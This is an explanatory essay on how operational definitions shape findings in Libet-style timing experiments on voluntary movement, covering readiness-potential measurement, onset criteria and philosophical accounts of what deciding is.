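# When Does a Decision Occur? How Definitions Shape the Results of Timing Experiments in Neuroscience

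## The experiments and what they measure

In timing experiments on voluntary action, researchers record brain and muscle activity around a movement and ask the person when they became aware of wanting or deciding to make it. The movement is self-initiated, meaning that the person chooses when to make it and no signal prompts it. Neuroscientists have recorded brain activity before such movements since 1964. The best-known experiment, which the physiologist Benjamin Libet and three colleagues published in 1983, found that this activity usually began several hundred milliseconds before people reported being aware of wanting to move. Many neuroscientists concluded that the brain decides before the person does, but that conclusion requires a rule for saying when the decision happened as well as the recordings.

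In one experiment, a student with electrodes on the scalp and right forearm watches a spot of light travel round a dial and at some moment flexes a wrist. The experimenter counts backward from the burst of activity in the forearm muscle. On average over many such trials, electrical activity at the top of the head begins to build about 535 ms before the burst. Asked afterwards, the student places the first awareness of wanting to move at about 200 ms before it. Schurger, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *What Is the Readiness Potential?*, cite an estimate that the point of no return, the last moment at which the student could still have cancelled the movement, is also about 200 ms before movement. Each of these times could count as the moment of decision, so the answer can vary by a third of a second without any instrument being misread.

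### Recording the brain and the muscle

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures small voltages between electrodes on the scalp and a reference point elsewhere on the head. It can track changes from one millisecond to the next, but the signal is faint and blurred because each electrode picks up the summed activity of a great many nerve cells through bone and skin. Electromyography (EMG) measures voltages over a muscle, where the signal is strong, so experimenters use the start of muscle activity as time zero.

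Even that zero depends on a convention. Libet set it at the moment when the muscle signal reached a preset size, and his subjects had practised moving briskly enough to reach that size within 10 to 20 ms of the first muscle activity. The limb starts to move roughly 50 ms later, according to the figures that Schurger and colleagues use. The choice of convention therefore shifts the zero by only a few hundredths of a second.

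In the early 1960s, researchers mostly used EEG to study how the brain responds to stimuli. They would repeat a flash or a click many times and average the recordings, aligned to the stimulus. A self-initiated movement has no stimulus to align to, and the brain activity of interest comes before the movement, which was the only event the equipment could detect. Hans Helmut Kornhuber, a neurologist in Freiburg, and his doctoral student Lüder Deecke solved this problem in the spring of 1964. They recalled in *Readiness for Movement* (Kornhuber and Deecke, 1989) that they stored the brain and muscle signals on magnetic tape, then turned the tape over and played it backward. Each movement now came first and could trigger the averaging of the brain activity that had preceded it.

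They told their subjects to move at irregular intervals and of their own free will. Deecke's *Experiments Into Readiness for Action* reports that two of the first traces averaged 400 and 512 movements, and that the potential started 1.25 to 1.5 seconds before the movement. For comparison, the experimenter sometimes flexed the subject's finger by pulling a string over a pulley, and no such potential preceded these passive movements. The full 1965 study, titled in English *Brain potential changes in voluntary and passive movements in humans*, covered 12 healthy subjects and 94 experiments, with more than 100 movements in each record. The potential was negative, rose slowly and reached 10 to 15 millionths of a volt. It was larger when subjects were engaged in the task and smaller when they were indifferent.

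Kornhuber and Deecke named it the *Bereitschaftspotential*, in English the readiness potential (RP). By 1989 they were describing the RP less cautiously, as the sign of the "planning, preparation, and initiation of volitional acts", which covers several different things. People plan and prepare for many actions they have not yet decided to take, so the description leaves open where in the build-up a decision would fall.

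Researchers have to average many trials to measure the RP because on a single trial it is about ten times weaker than the background activity. Schurger and colleagues put the usual minimum at more than 30 trials. To compute a movement-locked average, researchers line up the recordings on the moment movement began and take the mean voltage at each point before it. Background activity unrelated to the movement is as likely to raise the voltage as to lower it at any such point, so it tends to cancel, while anything that regularly accompanies the movement remains. If the background varies independently from trial to trial, averaging reduces it by a factor of the square root of the number of trials. Forty trials cut it to about a sixth, and 400 trials to a twentieth.

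The average does not describe any particular trial. A smooth slope in the average may be a cleaner version of a smooth slope in every trial, or it may come from quite different shapes that add up to a slope. Schurger and colleagues regard this as unresolved. The average also includes only stretches of recording that ended in a movement. Libet's subjects sometimes felt an urge, let it pass and waited for another. An urge that passed did not form a separate trial, because it produced no muscle burst with which to align a recording.

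### Timing an awareness

Libet used a clock to measure when people became aware of an urge, because electrodes do not register this. The idea goes back to Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, who had people watch a moving pointer and report where it stood when they noticed a sound or some other event. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) explain in *Decoding time from space* that the pointer moves at a known, steady speed, so a reported position converts directly into milliseconds. W time is the time a person reports in this way for first being aware of the urge, intention or decision to move.

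The conversion assumes that awareness occurs at one point in a single sequence of events. This causes little trouble for a click, but an urge might grow over a few hundred milliseconds, and the subject would still have to report one position on the dial. Han and colleagues argue that the clock is therefore much better suited to theories in which mental events occur one after another than to those in which several processes run at once.

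### Libet's experiment of 1983

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) recruited six right-handed college students. Much of one student's data was unusable because her RP was too small and her EEG too poor, which left five. After training, each attended six to eight half-day sessions, usually once a week.

Each trial began with a tone, after which the student relaxed for a few seconds and looked at the centre of a small oscilloscope screen about two metres away. A spot of light then began to circle the edge of the screen, once every 2.56 seconds, against a scale numbered like a clock face. The student had to wait for one full revolution and then, whenever they felt like it, flex the fingers or wrist of the right hand quickly and abruptly. Three of the students were also told in every session, and the others in the later sessions, to let the urge appear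 "on its own at any time without any preplanning". Each series of 40 trials yielded one averaged RP and 40 reported times.

The students' task depended on the series. In a W series, they reported when they were first aware of "wanting" to move. The experimenters also offered the words "urge", "intention" and "decision", and the students mostly settled on "wanting" or "urge". Later accounts are often less careful. *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action* (Shum, Galang and Brass, 2025) says that participants in the classic procedure report the moment they decided to press a key. Someone can want to move for a while before deciding to, so replacing "want" with "decide" changes what W time measures.

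In other series, the students reported when they had actually moved. In a control series, they stayed still while the experimenter delivered a faint electrical pulse to the back of the hand at an unpredictable moment, and then reported when they had felt it. Since the true time of the pulse was known, these reports gave a rough measure of each student's error with the clock.

Libet and colleagues sorted the averaged RPs by shape and by when the main rise began, which two investigators judged by eye. The sorting also followed what the students said about planning. Type I RPs came from series in which a student recalled some planning before at least a few of the 40 movements. In series with type II RPs, the student described all 40 movements as spontaneous. A few equally spontaneous series produced RPs that began even later, and Libet and colleagues called these type III. The times below are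 averages, in milliseconds before the muscle became active.

| Type of RP | Number of series | RP onset | W time | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: some planning ahead | 12 | 1,025 | 233 | about 800 |
| II: all spontaneous | 20 | 535 | 192 | about 350 |
| III: all spontaneous, late onset | 5 | 270 | 183 | about 90 |

The mean W time across the 37 W series was 204 ms before muscle activity. The averages of individual series ranged from 54 to 422 ms, a wide spread for five people doing the same task. Students placed the movement 86 ms before the muscle became active and the skin pulse 47 ms before it was delivered. If W reports were early by as much as the skin pulse reports, the corrected W time would be nearer 150 ms, which would widen the gap. The skin pulse control does not address other possible sources of error in W reports.

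The averaged RP began before the mean W time in every series, though in two of them by less than 20 ms. The paper relies most on the type II result, because the students recalled no planning there that could explain an early onset. The link between planning and an early onset is less certain, since Schurger and colleagues mention a later study, with more subjects, that found the opposite pattern. The onset time also depends heavily on how it is measured. When Libet's group used a measure based on the area under the curve, the type III onset moved from 270 to 517 ms.

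Because the RP emerges only from an average, Libet's group could not compare the start of brain activity on a given trial with the W time for that trial. They compared averages with averages, or individual W reports with the averaged RP. The second comparison still favoured Libet's ordering. In 26 of the 36 series examined this way, none of the 40 individual reports fell before the averaged onset.

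Libet and colleagues famously concluded from these results that the brain "evidently 'decides' to initiate" the movement, or at least prepares to do so, before there is any reportable awareness of a decision. The quotation marks around "decides" are theirs. The claim that the brain decides is much stronger than the claim that it prepares, because people can prepare for something before deciding to do it, as when someone packs a suitcase while still unsure about a trip. If the RP reflects preparation, then preparation began before W time. The stronger claim also requires that the brain had already settled on moving when the RP began, which no electrode recorded. What this would mean for conscious control is a separate question, and Libet himself left room for a conscious veto in the time remaining before the movement.

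### Rules for saying when something happened

An operational definition specifies which measurement counts as the occurrence of the thing studied. Nightfall, for example, can be defined in several ways. The U.S. Naval Observatory's *Rise, Set, and Twilight Definitions* defines sunset as the moment when the upper edge of the sun is on the horizon. Civil twilight ends when the centre of the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, after which people normally need artificial light for ordinary outdoor activities. Nautical twilight lasts until 12 degrees, which suits sailors who need to see the horizon to take star sights. Astronomical twilight lasts until 18 degrees, when the sun's scattered light is fainter than starlight.

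So a single evening has four defensible times for nightfall. The threshold of 6 degrees below the horizon is a convention, but an observer can still be wrong about when the sun reaches it on a given evening. If an astronomer and a motorist disagree about when night "really" fell, watching the sky more closely will not settle it.

The physicist Percy Bridgman turned this into a general doctrine in 1927. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his slogan: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On that view, two ways of measuring give two concepts, and Bridgman would let them share a name only if their results agreed wherever both could be applied. Decision times fail this test badly, because RP onset and W time both apply to the same 40 movements but differ by a third of a second in a typical type II series.

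Few philosophers now accept the doctrine in that form, because if a measurement defines a concept, it can never measure that concept badly. Psychologists came to use operational definitions more loosely, as provisional tools. Edward Tolman, who worked with rats, treated hunger as time since last feeding without supposing that this was all hunger is. A sick rat may go a day without food and not be hungry, and the rule would then wrongly classify it as hungry. If a rule for timing decisions is also treated as provisional, it can be criticized by asking whether the event it identifies does what a decision is supposed to do.

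### Two readings of the same recordings

According to the early-decision account, the brain decides to move when the readiness potential (RP) begins, about half a second before a spontaneous movement. On this view, the rest of the build-up carries out the decision, and the person becomes aware of it only after it has been made. Libet's stronger claim falls under this account.

On the late-decision account, the decision happens shortly before movement, and the earlier activity only leads up to it. Schurger and colleagues defend this reading with an accumulator model, in which a noisy quantity builds up and triggers movement when it reaches a threshold. The slope in the average can then appear without any event to start it. Similarly, if a river's daily gauge readings were lined up on the days it burst its banks, the average would climb for some time beforehand, even if nothing special had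 happened on the day the climb appears to begin. On this account, W time, at around 200 ms before movement, is close to the decision, so people report fairly accurately when they decided.

Libet and colleagues had considered a proposal of this kind, in which the brain "decides" only when neural activity reaches a threshold. They allowed that the crossing might coincide with W time, in which case the discrepancy would disappear. But they argued that something must still bias the activity towards the threshold, and that this bias must begin at the onset of the averaged RP. The proposal would then only divide the brain's initiation of the act into two stages, the first of which would still precede awareness.

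The reply depends on there being such a change at RP onset. On the late-decision account, there need not be one, because ordinary, constant fluctuations can carry the activity over the threshold by themselves. Schurger and colleagues consider the question open, though they prefer the late-decision account as the simpler one. Better recordings from single trials could show whether anything distinctive begins when the average starts to slope. They might not settle when the student decided, because someone could accept that something distinctive begins 535 ms before the movement and still hold that the student was only getting ready until the last 200 ms.

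## What deciding is, and which decision is being timed

Anyone who holds that the student was only getting ready until the last 200 ms must explain how deciding differs from getting ready, and neuroscience does not supply that explanation. In *How Does Neuroscience Affect Our Conception of Volition?*, Roskies (2010) found no agreed concept of volition, or the will, in either philosophy or science. Some writers use the word for the mental act of deciding, some for the intention that results, and some for trying to act. Roskies sorted the experimental work into five strands: starting an action, intending, deciding, inhibiting or controlling an action, and feeling oneself to be the one who acts. A result about one of these may not hold for another. For example, an experiment could show where in the brain a movement starts without showing when the person decided to make it.

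Attempts to standardise the vocabulary have only partly succeeded. In *Mele Lexicon*, Haggard, Mele and colleagues told applicants for research grants on free will how to use the key terms, but allowed two or more usages for several of them.

### Deciding as forming an intention

Many philosophers hold that deciding is a momentary mental action. Mele (2013), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, defines deciding to do something as the very brief action of forming an intention to do it. Thinking about what to do can take weeks, but on this definition it is not part of the decision. The intention begins in the act of deciding, not after it. Someone who compares two flats for a month and then settles on one made the decision at the end of the month.

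Mele also holds that decisions are partly a response to uncertainty about what to do. Where there is no uncertainty, a person can acquire an intention without deciding anything. A driver who stops at a red light intends to stop, but normally the question whether to stop never comes up. So a researcher who finds out when an intention began may not have timed a decision, because there may not have been one.

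The definition does not require a decision to be conscious. For Mele, a person makes a decision consciously when they are aware of making it at the time, so a person could also make a decision without being aware of it. The definition therefore does not rule out Libet's claim, although Mele rejects it on other grounds.

Several other things happen around a decision, and an experiment can easily time one of them instead. A student can want both to flex and to keep still, but once she has decided to flex, she no longer treats the matter as open. An urge is a want that pushes towards acting at once. Libet's students sometimes felt an urge and let it pass, so having an urge is not the same as deciding. Intending is a state that can last for months, and deciding is one of the events that can begin it. Preparing can start before the person has decided. Trying usually comes after deciding. Someone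 whose wrist is strapped to a table can decide to flex it, try, and fail. Someone who decides to phone a friend in the evening and then forgets never tries.

On Mele's account, being committed to an option means intending to take it, and the test is whether the person still treats what to do as an open question.

Not all researchers use these words this way. *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* treats wants and intentions to move as more or less the same thing, and reserves "urge" for a want that has become too strong to veto. Libet's students used "urge" for something they could let pass. *Computational modeling of attractor-based neural processes* adopts the view that intentions generally come before decisions, and that decisions are typically conscious. On Mele's definition, an intention to flex cannot come before the decision that forms it, so reporting that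 "the intention preceded the decision" would be a contradiction.

Intentions can also be divided into proximal intentions, which are intentions to act now, and distal intentions, which are intentions to act later. Mele's examples of forming a distal intention include deciding on Monday to spend Friday writing a report and deciding in March to visit friends in July. The wrist-flexing experiments concern proximal intentions, or something close to them.

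There is good evidence that distal intentions affect behaviour. Mele cites a study of women who strongly intended to examine their breasts for lumps during the next month. All of those asked to write down where and when they would do it examined their breasts, compared with 53 per cent of a comparison group. In a similar study of exercise, information about heart disease and encouragement alone raised compliance only from 29 to 39 per cent, while the same kind of written plan raised it to 91 per cent. Mele argues that being conscious of the plan must have helped, since it would be astonishing if women who had never been aware of their plans had all carried them out at the chosen time and place. That is plausible, but the first study compared people with and without a specific plan, not conscious plans with unconscious ones.

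### How ordinary speakers use the words

If deciding to do something is forming an intention to do it, anyone who decides to do it must also intend to. In 2016 the philosopher J. McGuire challenged this with a story about a company chairman. The chairman approves a programme that will raise profits, knowing that it will also increase carbon dioxide emissions, which he does not want. People agreed more readily that he decided to increase emissions than that he intended to.

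In *Deciding Without Intending*, Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) tested this result in five experiments. In the first, 209 people rated both statements on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Those who saw the deciding statement first rated it 5.87 on average and the intending statement 3.63. In the opposite order, the averages were 5.43 for deciding and 4.28 for intending. The other experiments varied how people were asked.

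| Experiment | What participants had to do | Said he decided | Said he intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (104 people) | Choose the better description: he decided (or intended) to cause the damage, or he knew the programme would cause it | 12% | 7% |
| 3 (106 people) | Select every true statement from a list of six | 58% | 13% |
| 4 (105 people) | Select what he decided, and what he intended: to start the programme, to increase emissions, both or neither (figures are for emissions) | 41% | 22% |
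| 5 (261 people) | Answer yes or no about one of five different stories | 73% | 48% |

The effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, once people could say that the chairman merely knew about the damage. The fourth gave a mixed result, because more than half of the participants denied both that he decided to increase emissions and that he intended to. Nolte and colleagues rely a good deal on the fifth experiment, in which the difference went the same way in all five stories, though it was not statistically significant in every one. In one story, a driver takes a scenic road to see the sunset, knowing it will make him late for dinner. Of those who read it, 85 per cent said that he decided to arrive late and 49 per cent said that he intended to.

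Nolte and colleagues conclude that "deciding" and "intending" are not synonyms in ordinary English. However, the emissions and the late arrival are both side effects of what the person set out to do. When the fourth experiment asked about starting the programme, which was the chairman's aim, 98 of the 105 participants said he decided to do it and 98 said he intended to. For a student in Libet's laboratory, flexing a wrist is likewise the aim, so these results give little reason to separate deciding from intending in that case. They do suggest that people untrained in philosophy use "decide" more loosely than Mele does, which complicates any experiment that asks them when they decided.

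### Whether deciding is something a person does

Mele's definition makes deciding an action, but some philosophers doubt that it is one. In *Deciding as Intentional Action*, Shepherd (2014) describes the difficulty before trying to solve it. When the basketball player Magic Johnson took a hook shot, he already intended to take one, and that intention guided his body. A person who has yet to decide intends to decide what to do, but this intention does not specify which option to pick. They also can't simply rely on their existing preferences, because thinking about the options can change them. For instance, picturing an option may reveal a drawback they had overlooked. It is therefore unclear how people control what they decide at the moment of deciding.

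One response is to accept that decisions happen to people. Galen Strawson describes most decisions as a kind of rational reflex that people experience as action. Wayne Wu is open to a similar view, in which people control their deliberation, which then ends automatically in a decision.

Shepherd replies by comparing deliberation to dancing. Someone who dances freely intends to dance but does not plan each swivel of the hips. Each swivel is still intentional, because the intention to dance, together with attention to the music and the other dancers, produces it. Deliberation is a similar skilled activity, in which people imagine, compare and test options. The intention to decide what to do keeps this activity going. When people attend to an option and recognise that it is time to settle on it, the same intention leads them to form a more specific intention to act on it. The decision gets its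 content from that option.

This shows how a decision could be an action, but the argument that it is one rests largely on the analogy with bodily movement. Shepherd supports the analogy with neurofeedback studies, in which people learn to control features of their own brain activity by watching it on a display. These studies suggest that the control of thought and the control of movement share some machinery, but they don't show that settling on an option works like swivelling the hips.

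This disagreement need not affect timing, because Strawson, Wu and Shepherd could all accept that a new intention begins at the end of deliberation and place it at the same millisecond. They would differ on whether the person did something at that millisecond. Shepherd's view does have one consequence for the experiments. It implies that an intention acquired without prior uncertainty or deliberation is not a decision. On this view, a student who feels an urge to flex and goes along with it, without wondering what to do, would not have decided to flex.

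### Deciding as a process, and doubts about a separate stage

Other researchers question whether a decision happens at a single moment. Marcel Brass and Patrick Haggard had distinguished three aspects of an intentional action: what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* treats these as phases of one extended process of intending, partly because the brain's preparation for an act is spread over time and across several regions. If deciding is also extended, it has no single exact time, and RP onset and W time could both fall within the same decision, the first near its start and the second near its end.

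The fact that the brain activity is spread over time does not by itself show that deciding is too. Mele can agree that the preparation is gradual and still say that it leads up to a brief act of settling. The extended view needs a further reason to count the early part of the process as deciding rather than as preparation for it.

Burnston, in *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action*, objects more specifically to a common picture of the mind, in which a reasoning system weighs beliefs and desires, forms an intention and passes it to the motor system to carry out. If this picture were right, the handover would be a natural time for the decision. Burnston argues that neuroscientists have found no such handover. They have found the relatively abstract states that precede action in many parts of the brain and at many different times before movement. It is also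 hard to see how the handover could work, because an intention to grasp an ice cream doesn't specify which grip to use on which cone or bowl, and moving the hand requires exact instructions.

Burnston instead proposes that deciding is a competition between possible actions, which the brain's perceptual and motor systems represent at the same time. One action wins when its activity reaches a threshold. Verbal plans and reasons can influence the competition without determining its result. Burnston cites recordings from monkeys in which neurons in the premotor cortex signalled both possible actions before a cue showed which was correct. When people in other experiments had to start reaching before they knew which of several targets was correct, their hands set off towards the average position of the targets. Their hands were moving before they had chosen a target, so some of the deciding can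 happen after a movement starts.

This evidence counts against a single command centre, at least for simple choices among visible objects. Burnston still accepts that there are decisions, and identifies a decision with the outcome of the competition. But Burnston denies that "intention" names one kind of mental state. The word can refer to a link between an action and its expected result, a mental image of a goal, or a plan in words. A researcher who wants to time the start of an intention would first have to say which of these they mean.

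The psychologist Tom James goes further in *Sensorimotor Mechanisms of Decisions and Actions* (2025). Writing only about the fairly simple choices that laboratories usually study, he argues that sensory and motor processes influence each other continuously, with no deciding stage between sensing and acting. He adds that decisions do not cause actions, since the same neural processes produce both. A decision is comparable to an object's centre of gravity, which describes how the object's mass is arranged but cannot push anything.

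In Indiana University's *We do not have a decider in our brain*, an article about the paper's publication in the *Journal of Cognitive Neuroscience*, James accepts that talk of decisions describes behaviour well, and he does not claim that people never decide. He compares people to a simple wall-following robot that seems to be pursuing a strategy, although its builders gave it only sensors, motors and a few connections between them.

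The robot shows that behaviour can look decided without a part that decides, but human brains may still have such a part. The claim about causes depends on treating decisions as non-physical, which many physicalists would not accept. Mele suggests that, for a physicalist neuroscientist, evidence that the brain states underlying an intention help to cause an action can count as evidence that the intention does. Even if James is right, decisions could still have times. A lorry's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, but there is a definite moment when it passes beyond the wheels and the lorry starts to tip over. Similarly, "she has settled on flexing" might become a correct description of the student at a definite moment.

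### The decisions within one session

Suppose that decisions do have times. A participant in a timing experiment still makes several of them, and a result about one may not apply to the rest. *The Brain in (Willed) Action* divides the tasks in this field by what they leave to the participant, which may be the choice of action, its timing, or whether to act at all. Roskies gives the mixture of such tasks as one reason why the results are hard to reconcile. In Libet's experiment, the decisions look like this:

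| Decision | When the student could have made it | Did Libet leave it to the student? |
|---|---|---|
| To take part | Days or weeks before the session | Yes |
| To flex at some point in the trial | On accepting the instructions, or at the start of the trial | Yes, as part of agreeing to the task |
| To flex now | Shortly before the movement | Yes |
| Which hand to use | Before or together with the decision to flex now | No, the instructions specified the right hand |

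Well before any RP began, the students had knowingly agreed to take part and to flex on each trial. So the claim that the brain decides before the person does can apply at most to the decision to flex now.

Even a single quick response may involve more than one decision. The University of Münster describes an EEG study, led by Florian Kolb and Dieter Kutz, in which the colour and meaning of a word determined whether participants should respond and with which hand. The analysis suggested two stages, with participants deciding whether to move in the first. A single time for "the decision" would not distinguish these stages.

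It is harder to establish whether a participant decides to flex at a particular moment. Suppose a student hears the instructions and adopts a policy: "Once the spot has gone round, I will flex as soon as I feel like it." She does not reconsider this during the trial. The spot circles, she feels an urge, and her wrist flexes. It is not obvious that she decided to flex at that moment.

On Mele's account, there may have been no such decision. Deciding requires some uncertainty about what to do, and she had none. She had settled on flexing, and her policy was to do so when the urge came. When it came, she acquired a proximal intention without having to settle anything. Similarly, a player who has agreed to stand up whenever a die shows six makes no new decision when a six comes up. The roll only determines when the player stands. Pacherie, a philosopher who has proposed a model of how intentions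 develop, argues that a distal intention continues to play a role after the corresponding proximal one has formed, so the earlier intention may still play a role once the movement begins.

Two points support the view that Libet's students made decisions during the experiment. First, the instructions left the exact time of movement open, so something had to settle it. Second, the students could let an urge pass, which suggests that whether to act on a given urge was sometimes an open question. Mele replies to the first point that when people have no reason to prefer one option to another, an automatic process may break the tie. For example, no one needs to decide which of several identical tins to take from a shelf. The second point is stronger, but it applies only to students who did treat acting on an urge as an open question.

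According to Shepherd, a person choosing between two equally good options may simply find themselves with an intention to take one. Or they may be briefly uncertain, notice that it does not matter which they choose, and take that as a reason to settle on one. Only in the second case have they decided, and this may take only an instant.

So two students could do the same trial, produce similar recordings and report similar W times, even though only one of them decided to flex now. By asking for unplanned urges, Libet's group may have encouraged students to adopt a policy that left them nothing to decide at the time. If so, those students made no decision to flex now that could be timed, and the RP and W time are evidence of how a proximal intention or an urge arises.

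Mele suggests asking a friend to flex a wrist several times during a conversation, and afterwards asking how often they were aware of intending to do it right then. He expects that many people would report little or no such awareness, though he offers this as a thought experiment and cites no data. If he is right, the awareness that Libet's students reported may have been largely a product of the instruction to look for it.

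### Choices that matter and choices that do not

In Libet's task, it made no difference when the student flexed, so Mele argues that it is risky to generalize from it to other decisions. His example at the other extreme is a man with terminal cancer who discusses suicide at length with his wife and children before deciding what to do. Conscious reasoning has an obvious role in that decision, but almost none in picking a moment to flex a wrist. Even if the brain makes the trivial choice unconsciously, it might not make the serious one the same way.

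Maoz and colleagues (2019) tested part of this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*. They recruited 20 people who were active in their communities and analysed data from 18. Each participant first rated 50 charities and campaigning organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support each with a $1,000 donation. In the main experiment, participants saw two causes on a screen and pressed a key with the left or right index finger as soon as they had decided.

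In deliberate blocks, participants pressed a key to choose which organisation might receive $1,000, and one participant's choice, picked by lottery, would lead to a real donation of that size. In arbitrary blocks, both organisations stood to receive $500 whichever key the participant pressed. The screen and the movements were otherwise the same. Half of the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. Participants also answered occasional memory questions, which checked that they were reading the names in both kinds of block.

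Participants treated the two tasks differently. They took 2.33 seconds on average over deliberate choices and 0.99 seconds over arbitrary ones. Deliberate choices slowed from 2.13 seconds for easy pairs to 2.52 seconds for hard ones, but difficulty made almost no difference to arbitrary choices. Deliberate choices matched the participant's earlier ratings 91 per cent of the time, and arbitrary choices 52 per cent, which is close to chance.

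A clear readiness potential (RP) preceded the arbitrary key presses, but before the deliberate ones, the average signal over the last half-second did not differ significantly from zero. The lateralized readiness potential, which starts later than the RP and reflects preparation of a particular hand, was the same in both conditions. The lack of a significant RP before deliberate presses therefore does not mean that people failed to prepare the movement.

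To test whether the RP was absent before deliberate choices rather than just small, Maoz and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the presence of an effect with how well they fit its absence. By convention, values below 0.33 count as real evidence of absence. The first analysis was inconclusive, with values of 0.47 for hard choices and 0.97 for easy ones. Measuring the signal against a later baseline gave a borderline value of 0.332. A test for a downward slope over the last second gave clearer evidence of absence, with values of 0.09 and 0.31. But 5 of the 18 participants still had a significant downward slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The safest reading is that the RP was much weaker before deliberate choices and may have been absent.

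Maoz and colleagues tested whether the longer response times for deliberate choices explained the difference in the RP. They compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, which brought the averages to 1.63 and 1.40 seconds, and the difference in the RP remained. Some other slow brain activity connected with weighing up the causes may still have partly masked an RP in the deliberate trials.

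These results are a serious problem for any general rule that a decision happens when the RP begins. Choosing which cause should get $1,000 is a much clearer example of deciding than pressing a key that makes no difference. Yet by that rule, we would identify a decision in the arbitrary choice and see little or no sign of one in the choice of cause. A defender of the early-decision account could limit the rule to arbitrary choices, but could then no longer conclude that, for decisions in general, the brain decides before the person does.

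Maoz and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not show that people make deliberate decisions consciously. They did not collect W times, partly because watching a clock can change the size of the RP. Instead, they treated the time of the key press as the time of the decision, assuming that people pressed as soon as they had made up their minds. The causes on the screen also prompted each response, so even the arbitrary presses were not self-initiated as Libet's wrist movements were.

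Maoz and colleagues explain the difference with a two-part accumulator model. One part adds up the values of the options and triggers deliberate choices. The other adds up random noise in the brain region beneath the electrode and triggers arbitrary choices. The model reproduces the pattern in the recordings, but this result is partly built in, because the modellers removed the noisy part's threshold for deliberate trials. The model therefore shows that the late-decision account can accommodate the results, but not that the account is correct.

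### How precise the everyday concept is

In ordinary life people rarely date a decision to the second. Shepherd's examples include President Truman's decision to drop the atomic bomb on Japan, which a historian might try to date to the day or the hour. In another example, Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left in a game, decided not to take it, and took a closer shot four seconds later. The situation lets us place that decision within a second or two. In both cases the precision comes from the surrounding events, and little of it comes from the meaning of "decide".

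The everyday concept sets some limits on when a decision can occur. A person cannot decide between two options before having any idea what they are. The decision normally comes no later than the action that carries it out, and afterwards the person treats the question as closed unless something reopens it. A rule that dated a donor's choice to before the two causes appeared on the screen would be wrong. But for a spontaneous wrist movement, these limits leave a window of at least half a second. Both 535 ms and 200 ms before the movement fall inside it, and the ordinary use of "decide" does not favour either. Mele's definition does not narrow the window much, because "very brief" does not specify a duration.

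For many purposes the difference would not matter. Mele considers someone who deliberates carefully, settles the question unconsciously, and feels themselves settle it a few hundred milliseconds later. During that interval they would feel that they were about to decide when they already had, but their conscious reasoning could still have played an important part in producing the decision.

A vague word can still refer to something with a precise boundary. People talked about death, for example, long before anyone could detect the last heartbeat electrically. Burnston describes a view on which everyday psychological terms refer to something real whose nature research can discover. If recordings showed that the brain switches abruptly from an unsettled state to a settled one, and that this switch both ends deliberation and leads to the movement, there would be a good case for calling the switch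 the decision and timing it to the millisecond. If they showed a gradual change, or several changes at different times, researchers could still pick a point and measure it exactly, but the point would be a convention, like the rule that civil twilight ends when the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon.

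## The onset of brain activity as the decision

The earliest candidate for such a switch is the start of the readiness potential (RP). Under the onset definition, a decision to move occurs when movement-related brain activity first departs from its baseline, which is its average level during an earlier part of the recording. The early-decision account relies on this definition. According to Mele, Libet was claiming by 1985 that people decide at RP onset when to flex.

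The definition has some appeal. Researchers can apply it without asking the person anything, and it picks out the first visible sign that a movement is on its way. But a first sign of movement is a decision only if certain other things are true. Schurger and colleagues identify three assumptions behind the claim that conscious will does not start these movements. Applied to the time of the decision, they are:

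1. The RP follows the decision to move.
2. The RP reflects a real process, which occurs on each trial and leads to the movement.
3. The onset of the RP marks the moment when that process begins.

If all three assumptions hold, the decision came no later than the onset. Placing it exactly at the onset also requires assuming that the process starts as soon as the brain has decided. Libet and colleagues treated the onset as the latest time at which brain activity could have started. They noted that the RP probably comes from a limited part of the brain and that other regions might have become active earlier.

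### How researchers calculate an onset

An EEG voltage has no natural zero, so researchers choose an early window, such as 4 to 3 seconds before the movement, and treat the average voltage there as the baseline. Some background activity remains after averaging across trials, so the averaged voltage fluctuates around the baseline even without any activity related to the movement. Researchers therefore need a criterion for when the voltage has left the baseline.

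*The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (Jeay-Bizot et al., 2026) applied three common criteria to recordings from 15 people who looked at photographs and pressed a button whenever they wanted to see the next one.

| Method | Rule for finding the onset | Onset before the button press |
|---|---|---|
| By eye | The last moment at which the averaged curve crossed the baseline | 1.13 s |
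| 90 per cent of area | The point reached, working back from the press, when 90 per cent of the area under the curve lies behind it (the by-eye onset marks the far end of the area) | 0.77 s |
| t-test | The first of three consecutive time points at which the voltage differed significantly from baseline across participants | 0.53 s |

All three analyses used the same recordings, electrode and baseline window. If the decision is defined as the onset, changing the statistic moves it by 0.6 seconds, more than the gap of about 350 ms between RP onset and W time in Libet's spontaneous series. All three onsets still fall well before the point 200 ms before movement, roughly where Libet's students placed their awareness. A defender of the onset definition could therefore still maintain that the brain started first, but could not date the decision to within half a second.

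The methods give different onset times because they measure different things. The onset judged by eye depends on when leftover background activity last happened to push the curve back to baseline. The t-test onset is when the departure from baseline becomes large enough to detect, which depends on how many people took part and how much they varied.

The area method places the onset too late even when the signal has no noise. Suppose the voltage rises in a straight line, starting at time *T* before the movement. The share of the area that falls within the last *t* is 1 − (1 − *t*/*T*)². Setting this equal to 0.9 gives *t* ≈ 0.68*T*, so a ramp that begins exactly 1 second before the movement has a 90 per cent onset 0.68 seconds before it.

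None of these methods can show whether the activity is related to movement. In other trials of the same experiment, the computer changed the photograph at an unpredictable time and the participants did nothing. The average activity before these changes also drifted from baseline, starting 1.01 seconds before the change when judged by eye and 0.22 seconds before it by t-test. Nobody had decided to move, and the drift probably reflected people waiting for the next picture. The onset definition refers to movement-related activity, so it does not count this drift as a decision, but researchers need something other than an onset method to exclude it.

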